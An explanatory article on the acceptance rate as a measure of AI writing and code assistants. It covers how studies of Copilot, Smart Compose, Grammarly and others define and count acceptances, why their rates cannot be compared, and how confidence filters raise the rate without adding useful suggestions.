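# Suggestion acceptance rate as a measure of AI writing assistants

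## What is counted when a writer accepts a suggestion?

An AI writing assistant is a program that suggests text to a person who is writing. A suggestion can be as short as one word or as long as a complete letter, and the writer may accept it, change it or ignore it. Email programs, word processors and web browsers now include such assistants. Programmers use similar tools, called code assistants, which suggest lines of code.

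An assistant's acceptance rate is the number of suggestions that users accepted divided by the number that the assistant showed them. Makers of assistants often use this rate as a proxy for how much their products help writers, because the rate is easy to measure and the help is not. Products differ in what they include in the two counts, so readers need to know what was counted to interpret a rate. Most of the detailed usage data concerns code, because makers of code assistants have published more of it than makers of prose assistants.

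### What "accept" means for different suggestions

The shortest suggestions are single words. A phone keyboard typically displays a few candidates for the next word above the keys, and the writer taps one to accept it. An inline suggestion appears at the cursor, usually in grey, and continues the sentence by a phrase or more. In Google's Smart Compose, which works this way in Gmail and Google Docs, the writer presses Tab to insert the grey text or keeps typing to reject it. A writer can also accept only part of a suggestion. In the experimental editor used in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), pressing Tab inserts a suggested sentence only as far as the next punctuation mark, so a writer can accept the opening clause without the rest.

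A grammar correction tool marks a word or phrase and proposes a replacement, so accepting the suggestion deletes something the writer wrote. Many corrections are plainly right or wrong, which is seldom true of a proposed next sentence, so a good spelling checker can reach a high acceptance rate more easily than a tool that proposes sentences.

Other assistants read a draft and return a list of revisions, which the writer accepts or rejects one by one. The suggestions in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) included new theoretical sources and more data for a research proposal, so accepting a single suggestion could change the text's argument. In a shared document, the decision may come late and from someone other than the person who asked for the suggestion. The users in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) accepted 136 AI suggestions that answered a human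 comment. They took 22 minutes on average to accept one, and almost 23 hours at most. In 48 cases, someone other than the user who accepted the suggestion had written the comment.

When the suggestion is a whole reply or a full draft, accepting it may only mean choosing where to start. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. For each patient message, the clinician saw an AI draft and chose to start from it or from a blank reply. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but only 227 replies (25%) both started from the draft and had a word match of 10% or more with it when sent. Some clinicians may have opened the draft by mistake and then cleared it. Either percentage could be reported as the tool's acceptance rate. According to *A scoping review of studies on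 secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

Writers sometimes accept a suggestion without approving of it. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with automatic suggestions, used the suggested text as a template to rework, and one described suggestions as "more like a default".

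### One suggestion, from opportunity to finished text

An opportunity is a moment at which the assistant could show a suggestion, such as when someone types "Thank you for" in an email and pauses. The term comes from the developers of GitHub Copilot, a widely used code assistant. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a point where the software estimates, by rules of thumb, that a completion might be appropriate. A cursor position in the middle of a word, for example, does not count.

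Most opportunities to make a suggestion do not end in an accepted one. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) describe a funnel in which Google's tools lose opportunities at every stage, because the model's confidence in its prediction is too low, the response comes too late, the prediction is poor, or the user does not notice it. Speed matters a good deal because a suggestion can become invalid while the user works. In CodeCompose, Meta's internal code assistant, one more keystroke or a cursor movement is enough to invalidate a suggestion. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) explains that a programmer may therefore dismiss a long suggestion before it appears.

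In the email, the assistant is quick enough for the words "your quick reply" to appear in grey, and the software logs the suggestion as shown. The log does not record whether the writer read it, and some companies use time on screen as a substitute for that evidence. If the writer presses Tab, the software records an acceptance, often with the number of characters inserted.

After accepting a suggestion, the writer may edit or delete it. Copilot's software recorded whether the accepted text was still there after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. It distinguished unchanged text from "mostly unchanged" text, for which the Levenshtein distance had to be below 33%. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

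The test gives an odd result for the email. "Prompt" is much closer in meaning to "quick" than "kind" is, but replacing "quick" with "prompt" takes six changes in a phrase of 16 characters, which is more than a third, so the suggestion would drop out of the count. With "kind", the suggestion would still count as mostly unchanged, because the replacement takes only four changes, or 25%.

### The measures and their formulas

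From these events one can calculate all the usual measures of use.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | suggestions shown ÷ opportunities |
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown |
| Text retention after time *t* | accepted suggestions still present after *t* ÷ suggestions accepted |
| Share of text | characters in the finished text that came from accepted suggestions ÷ all characters in the finished text |
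| Engagement (one version) | suggestions accepted ÷ hours of active use |
| User retention after time *t* | users from a starting group who are still active after *t* ÷ all users in that group |

Researchers use different names for these measures. Ziegler and colleagues call coverage "shown rate" and text retention "persistence rate". In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) call the share of text that comes from the assistant "AI reliance". They calculate it by character, and when a writer has edited a suggestion, they count only the characters that remain in their original order as the assistant's.

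Engagement covers how often and how much people use an assistant, regardless of the result, but it has no agreed formula. GitHub reports figures such as the average number of chat requests per active user, and groups Copilot users by the features they used on at least two of the past 28 days. Agarwal and colleagues treat the acceptance rate as a measure of engagement. However, a person who opens an assistant every day and rejects nearly everything has high engagement when measured by use, but a low acceptance rate.

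Text retention measures how much accepted text remains after minutes or hours, while user retention measures how many people keep using the assistant, usually over weeks or months. A writer may keep every accepted phrase and cancel the subscription the next day, or rewrite most of them and stay for years. A steady number of active users doesn't necessarily mean that people are staying, since newcomers can replace those who leave.

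### A worked example: GitHub Copilot in 2022

Ziegler and colleagues published usage data for 2,047 programmers who had answered a survey about their productivity while trying out Copilot. Over four weeks in early 2022, the average user had 13,085 opportunities to receive a suggestion. Copilot showed 1,872 suggestions, the user accepted 504, and 241 of those were unchanged ten minutes later.

Users saw suggestions at 1,872 of 13,085 opportunities, so coverage was 14%. They accepted 504 of those suggestions, an acceptance rate of 27%. Multiplying coverage by the acceptance rate shows that users accepted a suggestion at 4% of opportunities. After ten minutes, 241 of the 504 accepted suggestions were unchanged, a text retention rate of 48%. Users therefore accepted and left unchanged 13% of the suggestions they saw. Engagement averaged 77 hours of editor use per user, with between six and seven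 suggestions accepted an hour.

All of these numbers describe the same people doing the same work. The 4% measures how often Copilot had something acceptable to offer at a suitable moment, and the 13% measures how often a displayed suggestion was accepted and still unchanged ten minutes later. The retention rate depends on how strict the test is. After ten minutes, 48% of the 504 accepted suggestions were unchanged, but on average 382, or 76%, were at least mostly unchanged. Of the 263 that users had altered or removed by then, about 140 had been only lightly edited.

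The data are not enough to calculate the share of text that came from accepted suggestions, because they include the length of those suggestions (about 51 characters each) but not the length of everything else. They also come from people who chose to answer a survey, and who accepted slightly more than Copilot users in general.

### Where definitions differ

Meta's figures in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) include only suggestions shown for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the programmer had a chance to read them. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same minimum to rejected suggestions at Google.

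Such a limit can change the acceptance rate considerably. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 65 people in India and the United States wrote short texts with inline suggestions of up to ten words. They saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%. They dismissed 68.8% of the rejected suggestions within half a second, nearly always by continuing to type. Excluding those raises the acceptance rate to 31%, and Google's longer limit would raise it at least as much.

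The acceptance rate also depends on how it is averaged. The 12.3% comes from pooling all suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a rate for each writing task and averaged those, which gave 25% for the Indian participants and 19% for the Americans. Pooling gives more weight to tasks in which the writer saw many suggestions. If one writer accepts 8 of 20 and another accepts 5 of 180, the average of their rates is 21%, but the pooled rate is 6.5%. For Copilot, averaging each user's rate instead of pooling changes the result only from 27% to 26%.

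An assistant can offer suggestions automatically or wait for the writer to ask. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023) compared the two approaches with eight students in each group. Students who received automatic suggestions accepted 35% in a familiar writing task and 41% in an unfamiliar one, while those who had to ask accepted 54% and 63%. This is weak evidence about the effect of asking, because the automatic suggestions were a few words from Smart Compose and the requested ones were several sentences from GPT-3, an early large language model. But there was a similar gap at Google, where programmers accepted 45% of automatic completions and 68% of the edits they had requested. People who ask have already decided that they want help, whereas automatic suggestions also appear when help is unwanted, and each of those adds to the denominator of the acceptance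 rate.

A writer who reads a suggestion and types the same words by hand has used it, though most software records a rejection. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) count this as acceptance in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, their study of programming students. They count it as rejection when a student presses Tab and immediately changes the inserted code, but Pereira and colleagues count inserted text as accepted even if the writer later removes it.

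Hutchison and colleagues report that students, on average, accepted about 17 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, typed out 1 by hand, accepted and then modified 18, accepted and then deleted fewer than 1, and ignored 36. Their own definition gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every press of Tab, and nothing else, gives about 48%.

Measures of later editing have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues report that writers modified at least one suggestion in about 60% of tasks. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the same experiment in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, but defined the modification rate as modified suggestions divided by all suggestions. For participants who wrote under ordinary conditions, they report a modification rate of 11.4% and an acceptance rate of 8.7%. People can modify only suggestions they have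 accepted, so these two figures cannot have the same denominator, regardless of the stated definitions.

For *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) collected 1,445 writing sessions in which writers could press a key to see five suggestions. Writers accepted a suggestion in 72.3% of these requests. Counted per suggestion, the acceptance rate would be about 14%, because writers could pick only one of the five.

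When Copilot answers a chat request with code, GitHub counts each block of code as a separate output. But it counts each click on a button such as "insert" or "copy" as one acceptance, however many blocks the request produced, and it doesn't count copying with Ctrl+C. If a grammar checker followed this rule, a writer who approved twenty corrections with one click on "accept all" would add one acceptance, whereas a product that logged each correction would record twenty.

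### Why rates from different products cannot be compared

The figures below all go by the name of acceptance rate.

| Source | What the assistant offered | Suggestions in the denominator | What counted as accepting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Automatic code completions | All shown | Inserting, even if edited later | 27% |
| *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* | Automatic code completions | On screen for 750 ms or more | Inserting | 22% |
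| Tabachnyk and colleagues | Automatic code completions | All accepted, plus rejected ones visible for 750 ms or more | Inserting | 45% |
| Hutchison and colleagues | Automatic single lines of code | All shown | Inserting without an immediate edit, or typing out by hand | about 25% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Automatic phrases in prose | All shown | Inserting | 12% |
| Lee and colleagues | Five requested continuations in prose | Requests | Picking one of the five | 72% |

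The acceptance rate in *CoAuthor* was six times the rate that Agarwal and colleagues found, but this doesn't mean its tool was six times as good. The *CoAuthor* tool offered five suggestions when writers asked for them, while the other interrupted people, often while they were typing. Meta's 22% and Google's 45% look more comparable because both are for automatic completions and use the 750-millisecond limit, but the models, programmers, years and coverage differ. An acceptance rate doesn't measure coverage, so an assistant that makes suggestions only when its model's confidence is very high can have a high rate and still contribute very little.

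The acceptance rate also doesn't account for the length of suggestions, so one accepted word counts as much as one accepted paragraph. At Meta, multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those displayed but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. In prose writing, two tools can rank in opposite order by acceptance rate and by the share of text they contribute. In a study by Gao and colleagues, participants who wrote under ordinary conditions accepted only 8.7% of suggestions, yet 36% of their finished text came from the assistant. In *CoAuthor*, the acceptance rate was eight times as high, but the assistant's share of the text was 27%.

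The share of text is no more reliable for comparisons, even within one company. Google calculates it from what programmers enter, not from the finished code, so accepted characters count even if someone deletes them later. Chandra and Tabachnyk put the share at 50% for 2024, and Tabachnyk and colleagues put it at 28.7% for March 2025, but the two calculations treat pasted text differently. The earlier one left it out of the denominator. The later one included all but the largest pastes, and the pastes it included made up about 59% of the text counted. Without pasted text, the share for March 2025 was 70.6%.

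## Why do product teams rely on the acceptance rate?

Product teams mostly use the acceptance rate to compare two versions of the same assistant, so the differences between products matter much less. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its users, a trial known as an A/B test. Both halves have the same interface and counting rules, and similar people doing similar work. If their acceptance rates differ by more than chance would produce, the new model caused the difference.

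### What the rate has in its favour

The rate costs little to collect because the software already logs every suggestion it shows and every press of Tab. Paying people to judge the finished writing costs far more, and with private text it may be impossible. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain that nobody on their team at Google could look at the emails the assistant learned from; the team could still count clicks.

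The data also arrive quickly. The 2,047 programmers in the Copilot study saw about 3.8 million suggestions in four weeks and accepted or passed over each one. At that pace, 1,500 programmers see 100,000 suggestions in a day. If a company showed 100,000 suggestions from each of two equally good models, and users accepted about 27%, the two acceptance rates would seldom differ by more than 0.4 percentage points by chance. The real margin is somewhat wider because one person's decisions tend to be similar, but a large company can still detect a small improvement within days.

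Microsoft, drawing on hundreds of thousands of A/B tests, lists six properties of a good metric, including sensitivity, efficiency and ease of interpretation. The acceptance rate does well on those three. Microsoft also warns that a metric may have all six and still not be good enough.

Another advantage is that the writer, who knows what the text should say, makes the decision. A rater who reads "Thank you for your quick reply" can't tell whether the reply was quick, but the writer can. She also decides during her own work, on an email that will go out under her name.

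Tests on stored text don't fully show how well an assistant works in actual use. Ziegler and colleagues cite IntelliCode, a Microsoft tool that suggests which function a programmer might call next. The correct function was among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in tests on stored code, but only 70% of the time in actual use.

Only organisations with access to many users can collect this kind of evidence, so the rate is far more common in companies than in academic research. In *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, Borst and Sobernig (2026) reviewed 405 publications from 2017 to 2024 about tools that suggest code. Of the evaluations they found, 70% used no human participants and 1.6% observed people doing their own work. Six of the 92 publications they examined in detail used the acceptance rate.

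### Google's email assistants

Smart Reply, a feature of Google's Inbox email app, offered three short replies to an incoming message, and phone users could choose one with a single tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) report in *Smart Reply* that it assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox. They call this share their most important measure of the whole system.

The 10% is the share of all replies sent from phones that people wrote with Smart Reply. It is not an acceptance rate, because the denominator includes replies to messages for which Smart Reply had offered nothing. A team can therefore raise this figure by making better suggestions or by making more of them. Smart Reply made suggestions for about 11% of incoming messages, and Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth showing slightly too many, since an unused suggestion inconveniences the user very little. Doing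 so could increase the share of replies written with Smart Reply while reducing its acceptance rate.

Kannan and colleagues used the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click, to test one part of their system. The model tended to suggest positive replies. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", its ten highest-ranked replies all meant yes. They therefore added a step that removed replies with the same meaning and, where necessary, replaced the third suggestion with a refusal. When they turned this step off for some users, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 20% down to 18.5%.

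The acceptance rate works well for this kind of question because the two versions differed in one respect, the suggestions were short enough to read at a glance, and users could easily tell whether a reply matched what they meant.

Smart Compose followed, and Chen and colleagues report that it saved users more than one billion characters of typing a week. The total is large partly because Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users. It averages less than one character per user per week, although many of those users may not have had the feature. The total also doesn't account for the time people spend reading suggestions, including the ones they reject.

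### Choosing a model before users see it

A/B tests take few resources per suggestion, but a team with dozens of candidate models can't test them all on the public. Chen and colleagues needed a score that they could calculate from stored emails and that would rise and fall with the live-product measures they cared about, so they used ExactMatch.

To calculate it, the software takes an email that someone has already written, gives the model the beginning of a sentence and compares the model's continuation with the writer's. A suggestion of *N* words counts as a match only if every word is the same as in the original:

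ExactMatch@*N* = suggestions of *N* words that match the original exactly ÷ all suggestions of *N* words

If the writer's sentence was "Thank you for your quick reply" and the model is given "Thank you for", the suggestion "your quick reply" counts as a three-word match. The suggestion "your prompt reply" scores zero, although many writers would accept it. The overall score is a weighted average for suggestions of up to 15 words.

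A model could get a high score by making suggestions only when the next word is obvious. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adjusting each model's confidence threshold until all the models had the same coverage.

Longer suggestions are much less likely to match what the writer typed. Of the models with reported ExactMatch scores, the smallest and largest both scored 85% on single words, but on five-word suggestions the smallest scored 32% and the largest 44%. Because most suggestions were short, their overall scores were almost equal, at 67.0% and 67.7%. The larger model took about four times as long to produce a suggestion, and Smart Compose had to answer 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds. The team judged most of the more advanced models too slow for Gmail.

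There is some evidence that ExactMatch predicts what users do. When Google combined the general model with a small one trained on each user's own sent emails, ExactMatch rose by about 10% in relative terms and the click-through rate by about 6%. This is a single comparison, so it doesn't establish how well the score would rank a set of models.

A model with a perfect ExactMatch score would predict what people were already going to write, so it would only save them typing. The acceptance rate also counts accepted wording that the writer would not have chosen without help. That makes it a better measure for an assistant that is supposed to contribute ideas or improve sentences, provided that people accept such wording because it is better.

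### The Copilot survey

Product teams usually count acceptances because they assume that an assistant helps more when people accept more of its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub thought this was not obvious and tested it. They emailed 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot and had agreed to receive messages, and got 2,047 responses (12%) that they could match to usage logs.

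Survey respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Other statements concerned speed, frustration, code quality and learning. The answers to the different statements were closely related, so the researchers averaged each person's answers into one productivity score and compared it with dozens of measures of use.

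| Measure of use | Correlation with the productivity score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes ÷ suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Text retention after ten minutes, mostly unchanged | 0.04 |
| Total suggestions shown | 0.01 |
| Text retention after ten minutes, unchanged | 0.00 |

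A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other can account for. The acceptance rate was the best single predictor of how productive people felt, but its correlation of 0.24 accounted for only about 6% of the variation (0.24² ≈ 0.058). The best second measure to add, the number of suggestions shown per hour, accounted for only roughly another 0.2%.

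Text retention, the share of accepted text that stayed unchanged, predicted almost nothing. Ziegler and colleagues had expected it to be informative, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time reading and removing it.

The second row of the table is consistent with this, even though that measure also depends on whether text survived. Its denominator is all the suggestions shown, so it equals the acceptance rate multiplied by text retention, and most of its predictive power probably comes from the acceptance rate. Among accepted suggestions, whether the text survived was only weakly related to how productive the person felt.

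Ziegler and colleagues explain this by pointing out that programming is more than typing, so a rough template that the programmer has to rework can be more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. If they are right, editing is an ambiguous signal, because people edit both suggestions that gave them a good start and wrong ones, and the two cases could cancel out in the data. The explanation is plausible for prose too, since a clumsy first paragraph may help a writer get started, but the study did not include prose, and the researchers proposed the explanation only after seeing the results.

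The paper acknowledges that the study found a correlation and did not test whether accepting more suggestions causes higher productivity. It gives the example of a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident, who would probably not become more productive. The study also measured only perceived productivity, for one product with one underlying model.

Another problem with the survey is that all twelve statements were favourable to Copilot. Someone who likes the product may accept more of its suggestions and also agree more readily with praise of it, even if it saves them no time. This would produce a correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity without any real gain. Users also accepted more suggestions in Python and JavaScript than in some other languages, but language accounted for only 17% of the variation in perceived productivity that the acceptance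 rate explained.

GitHub presented the finding more confidently to the general public. GitHub's *Research* divides users into four groups by how useful they found Copilot and describes a "stark difference" between the groups' acceptance rates. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.24, since the averages of large groups can differ clearly even when individuals vary too much for useful prediction. A manager therefore can't use the rate to tell which employees benefit from Copilot. A product team has a stronger case for using it because the team compares large groups, but it still has to assume that if satisfied users have higher acceptance rates than dissatisfied ones, a better model will also have a higher rate than a worse one.

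Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate for comparing small changes to a model. They advise against judging quality by it alone, especially when other aspects of the product have changed.

### Weekends and working hours

The acceptance rate can also change when the product stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues examined four weeks of data from Copilot users in the United States. Users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours on weekdays (7 a.m. to 4 p.m. Pacific time), 23% at other times on weekdays and 23.5% at weekends.

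People may accept more suggestions in their free time because they are more relaxed. It could also be that different people are programming then, or that people are working on personal projects for which Copilot makes better suggestions. To separate these explanations, the researchers built a statistical model that accounted for when each person usually worked.

After allowing for people's habits, working hours changed the acceptance rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. But people who did most of their programming in office hours had lower acceptance rates in general. Acceptance rates were also lower when people worked at times that were unusual for them, so an office worker who occasionally programmed on a Saturday accepted a smaller share of suggestions than usual.

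The acceptance rate differs by 2.3 percentage points between working hours and weekends, which is more than many of the improvements a product team might hope to detect. If a company releases a new model on Friday and compares the weekend's rate with Thursday's, it may attribute to the model a change caused by different people using the product. A randomised A/B test avoids this mistake because both versions run at the same time, but a customer looking at a chart of the rate over several weeks could still make it.

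### What vendors and customers do with the rate

Many customers now see charts of the acceptance rate. In February 2026, GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a usage dashboard for companies that buy Copilot. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* lists acceptance rate as one of the main categories of data, along with adoption, engagement and lines of code.

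In its guide to the dashboard, GitHub tells customers that a rising acceptance rate suggests growing trust and usefulness, while a fall may mean that suggestions are unsuitable or that something is interrupting people's work. This goes beyond the findings of the 2022 study, which compared different people over the same period and did not track how each person's rate changed. GitHub does advise customers to combine the figures with surveys.

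Other companies sell dashboards that include the same data. DX's *GitHub Copilot adoption* describes separate acceptance rates for code completions and chat. Software.com's *GitHub Copilot Metrics* calls the rate a direct measure of the quality and relevance of suggestions. That claim is hard to defend because the rate also depends on who is programming.

Some engineering managers use the rate for a more modest purpose. In an article by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, one interviewee describes it as a measure of engagement, which matters to a company because it is paying for the tool. Another view in the article is that the rate mattered more when companies were still finding out whether code assistants were useful at all. The rate is also less informative for customers whose programmers have moved from completions to agents, which carry out whole tasks. GitHub's dashboard tracks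 that move separately.

Among makers of prose assistants, Grammarly has published the most about how it uses acceptance. Around 2021, Grammarly, whose software corrects mistakes and suggests changes to clarity and tone, introduced a button that accepted a group of suggestions at once. Before building it, the team decided to judge it by the share of grouped suggestions that users accepted and did not later undo, and set a target of 95%. About six weeks after the launch, the figure was around 98%.

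That 98% covers only what happened after people clicked the button. They clicked it only about 44% of the times it appeared, and about 13% of the times when it covered just three suggestions. A low undo rate also shows only that people seldom noticed a change they disliked. Acceptance data still helped the team. Users accepted corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation much more readily than suggestions about clarity or tone, so the team limited the button to changes that people were likely to want.

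More recently, Grammarly (2024) evaluated a phone keyboard that learns each user's vocabulary. One test was whether people accepted more suggestions and reversed fewer. Grammarly reported that acceptances rose slightly and reversals fell significantly, but gave no figures for either.

Grammarly also shows acceptance data to the organisations that buy its product. Grammarly's *Analyze my team's writing performance* describes a dashboard that shows customers the percentage of suggestions their employees accepted. Another chart has lines for the number of people connected to Grammarly, the number writing with it and the number who accepted a suggestion. Grammarly says the lines should ideally be close together, and that a gap may be an opportunity to promote the product. But a gap could also mean that some employees make few mistakes.

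Grammarly raised nearly the same objection when it designed a score for the quality of an organisation's communication. Its *From Words to Value* (2025) gives the example of a child who accepts ten suggestions in an email and an English professor who makes no mistakes and so receives none. If the score counted accepted suggestions, the child would rank as the better communicator. Grammarly therefore based the score on the number of suggestions that remain in the text, usually per 1,000 words, where a lower number is better.

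This solves the professor's problem, but the score still depends on acceptance, because accepting a suggestion normally removes it from the count whether or not it improved the text. The same applies to the "Sessions Improved" measure. Grammarly's *Review member usage analytics* defines an improved session as one that ends with fewer mistakes than it began with, and Grammarly's software determines what counts as a mistake. For stronger evidence, the company has run randomised trials, described in *The Causal Effects of AI at Work* (2025), in which some employees received a version with no suggestions.

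Microsoft gives its customers figures on use more than on acceptance. It provides business customers with a dashboard for its assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, which is also called Copilot. The dashboard's main unit is the "action". When a customer asked how to exclude actions that had not helped the user, Microsoft replied that it counted any interaction with Copilot's chat or other features, but counted automatic summaries only if someone viewed them. An employee who asks for a draft and throws it away therefore still adds to the total. Microsoft (2026) announced further measures, which it describes as "intent-based usage", for Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint.

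Microsoft uses more varied measures internally. For features based on large language models, it recommends looking at whether people return to a feature, how they rate its answers with a thumbs up or down, and how much they change a request before trying again. Small changes between successive requests suggest that the first answer was not what the person wanted. Microsoft also advises customers to consider the quality of the response and the effort people need to get a usable result.

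Very little of the resulting data on prose is public. Google's two papers give relative changes in the click-through rate but not the rate itself. Grammarly shows each customer its own percentage and has published figures for individual features, but it does not appear to have published an overall acceptance rate. Microsoft does not appear to have published one either for the text that Copilot drafts in Word and Outlook. *Understanding the Suggestions found report*, from Writer, another maker of writing software, describes a dashboard that counts the suggestions found in employees' documents, by category. Public evidence of how often people accept suggested phrases in prose therefore comes mainly from academic experiments, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues.

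## How can the rate rise when the suggestions are no better?

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, so it rises when users accept more suggestions or when the assistant shows fewer that they would reject. It also depends on how text is divided into suggestions, how long each suggestion is, who is writing, and what they are writing. All of these can change while the model that writes the suggestions stays the same.

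### Showing fewer suggestions

Many assistants estimate how likely each suggestion is to be right and show only those above a threshold. Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. The team raises the threshold, which hides the 25 suggestions with the lowest estimates. Users would have accepted only one of those, so they now accept 26 of 75. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 35%, even though users accept one fewer suggestion.

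Hiding any group of suggestions that users accept less often than average raises the acceptance rate, even if some of them are good. An assistant might make 100 suggestions, of which users would accept 27. If its developers hid 40 suggestions, including 8 that users would have accepted, the rate would rise from 27% to 32% (19 of 60), but users would lose 30% of the suggestions they wanted.

Copilot had a filter of this kind by 2022, when Parth Thakkar examined the software. He found that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

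*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate filter, built from two weeks of Copilot data on 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. When a programmer pauses, one model uses the code and the programmer's recent actions to predict whether they would reject a suggestion. Someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, will probably reject the next one, so the software doesn't need to generate it. If the first model's prediction is uncertain, the software generates the suggestion, and a second model, which also takes the suggestion as input, determines whether to show it.

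The researchers tested the filter on stored data that showed whether programmers had accepted or rejected each suggestion. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. At one setting, the filter hid 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For every 100 suggestions, it would therefore have removed about 24 that programmers rejected and 1.3 that they accepted, which raises the rate to 28.3%. At a stricter setting, it hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. That raises the rate to 38%, but it also hides a fifth of the accepted suggestions. The researchers report 45.6% for the stricter setting and warn that this is probably an overestimate. The figure is too high because their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 accepted suggestions for every 100 shown.

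There is a good argument for hiding some suggestions, because reading them takes time. Mozannar and colleagues calculate the lowest chance of acceptance at which showing a suggestion saves time on average:

Minimum chance = (time to read the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the passage by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 2 seconds to read. The user would need 14 seconds to write the passage by hand or 4 seconds to edit the suggestion, so accepting it saves 10 seconds of writing. Showing it saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. For a longer suggestion that takes 5 seconds to read and 10 to edit but replaces a minute of writing, the minimum chance is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. A team that applies the 20% threshold to both will hide some long suggestions that would have saved time.

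The researchers could not predict the times well enough to use the full formula. Their best model of reading time accounted for only 13% of the variation, so the filter uses only the chance of acceptance. They also note that a rejected suggestion may still be useful, which the calculation ignores, and that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

For prose, a wrong suggestion may delay the writer very little. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) asked nine people to type 42 sentences with and without inline suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. In a simulation that included these delays, the threshold for showing a suggestion that saved the most time was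 zero. This means the assistant should always show its best guess, which would give it a low acceptance rate.

That result probably understates the harm from interruptions. The participants were copying sentences, so a wrong suggestion could not make them lose track of what they wanted to say. The simulation also assumed that each character took 521 milliseconds to write, a figure from an experimental handwriting device. Most people type faster than that, so the simulation overstates the time they would save per character. According to the paper, people also don't like constant suggestions, so they must care about something besides speed.

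### What filters do to real users

JetBrains, which makes programming software, has run live A/B tests of a filter trained to predict whether users will accept a completion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% for Python, 47% for Java and 48% for Kotlin. These increases are relative, so a 48% increase would raise JetBrains users' normal acceptance rate from about 31% to about 46%.

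Over the same period, the share of text that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each, and none of the three falls was statistically significant. But all three were in the same direction, and JetBrains's tests on stored data had predicted a fall. The company treats this share as its main measure of completion quality, so the filter may have made the product slightly worse by that measure while greatly improving its acceptance rate.

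The filter appears to have reduced annoyance. Users dismissed suggestions (by pressing Escape, clicking away or moving the cursor) 15% to 37% less often, depending on the language, but only the drop in Java was statistically significant.

JetBrains also tested a model that decides whether to request a completion. The team set it to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that people worked differently when they saw fewer completions, which created more opportunities for new ones. Calculations from stored data, such as those for the Microsoft filter, can't show this effect because they assume that the programmer's other actions would have stayed the same.

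*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate published filter. Its data covered about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 programmers at a large technology company, who accepted roughly 10% of them. In later data from the same company, programmers had accepted 86% of the suggestions that the filter approved, but the filter also rejected 14% of the suggestions they had accepted. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users would accept about 100 without the filter. With it, they would see about 100 and accept 86. The acceptance rate would rise from 10% to 86% even though the assistant had produced no additional useful suggestions.

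The filter relies little on the suggestions themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ meaningfully in length or in similarity to the code before them. The two most useful predictors were the version of the programming software and the share of suggestions that the programmer had accepted in the past. A filter like this would mostly show suggestions to people who already accept many of them. People who seldom accept would see very few, so they would add little to the denominator.

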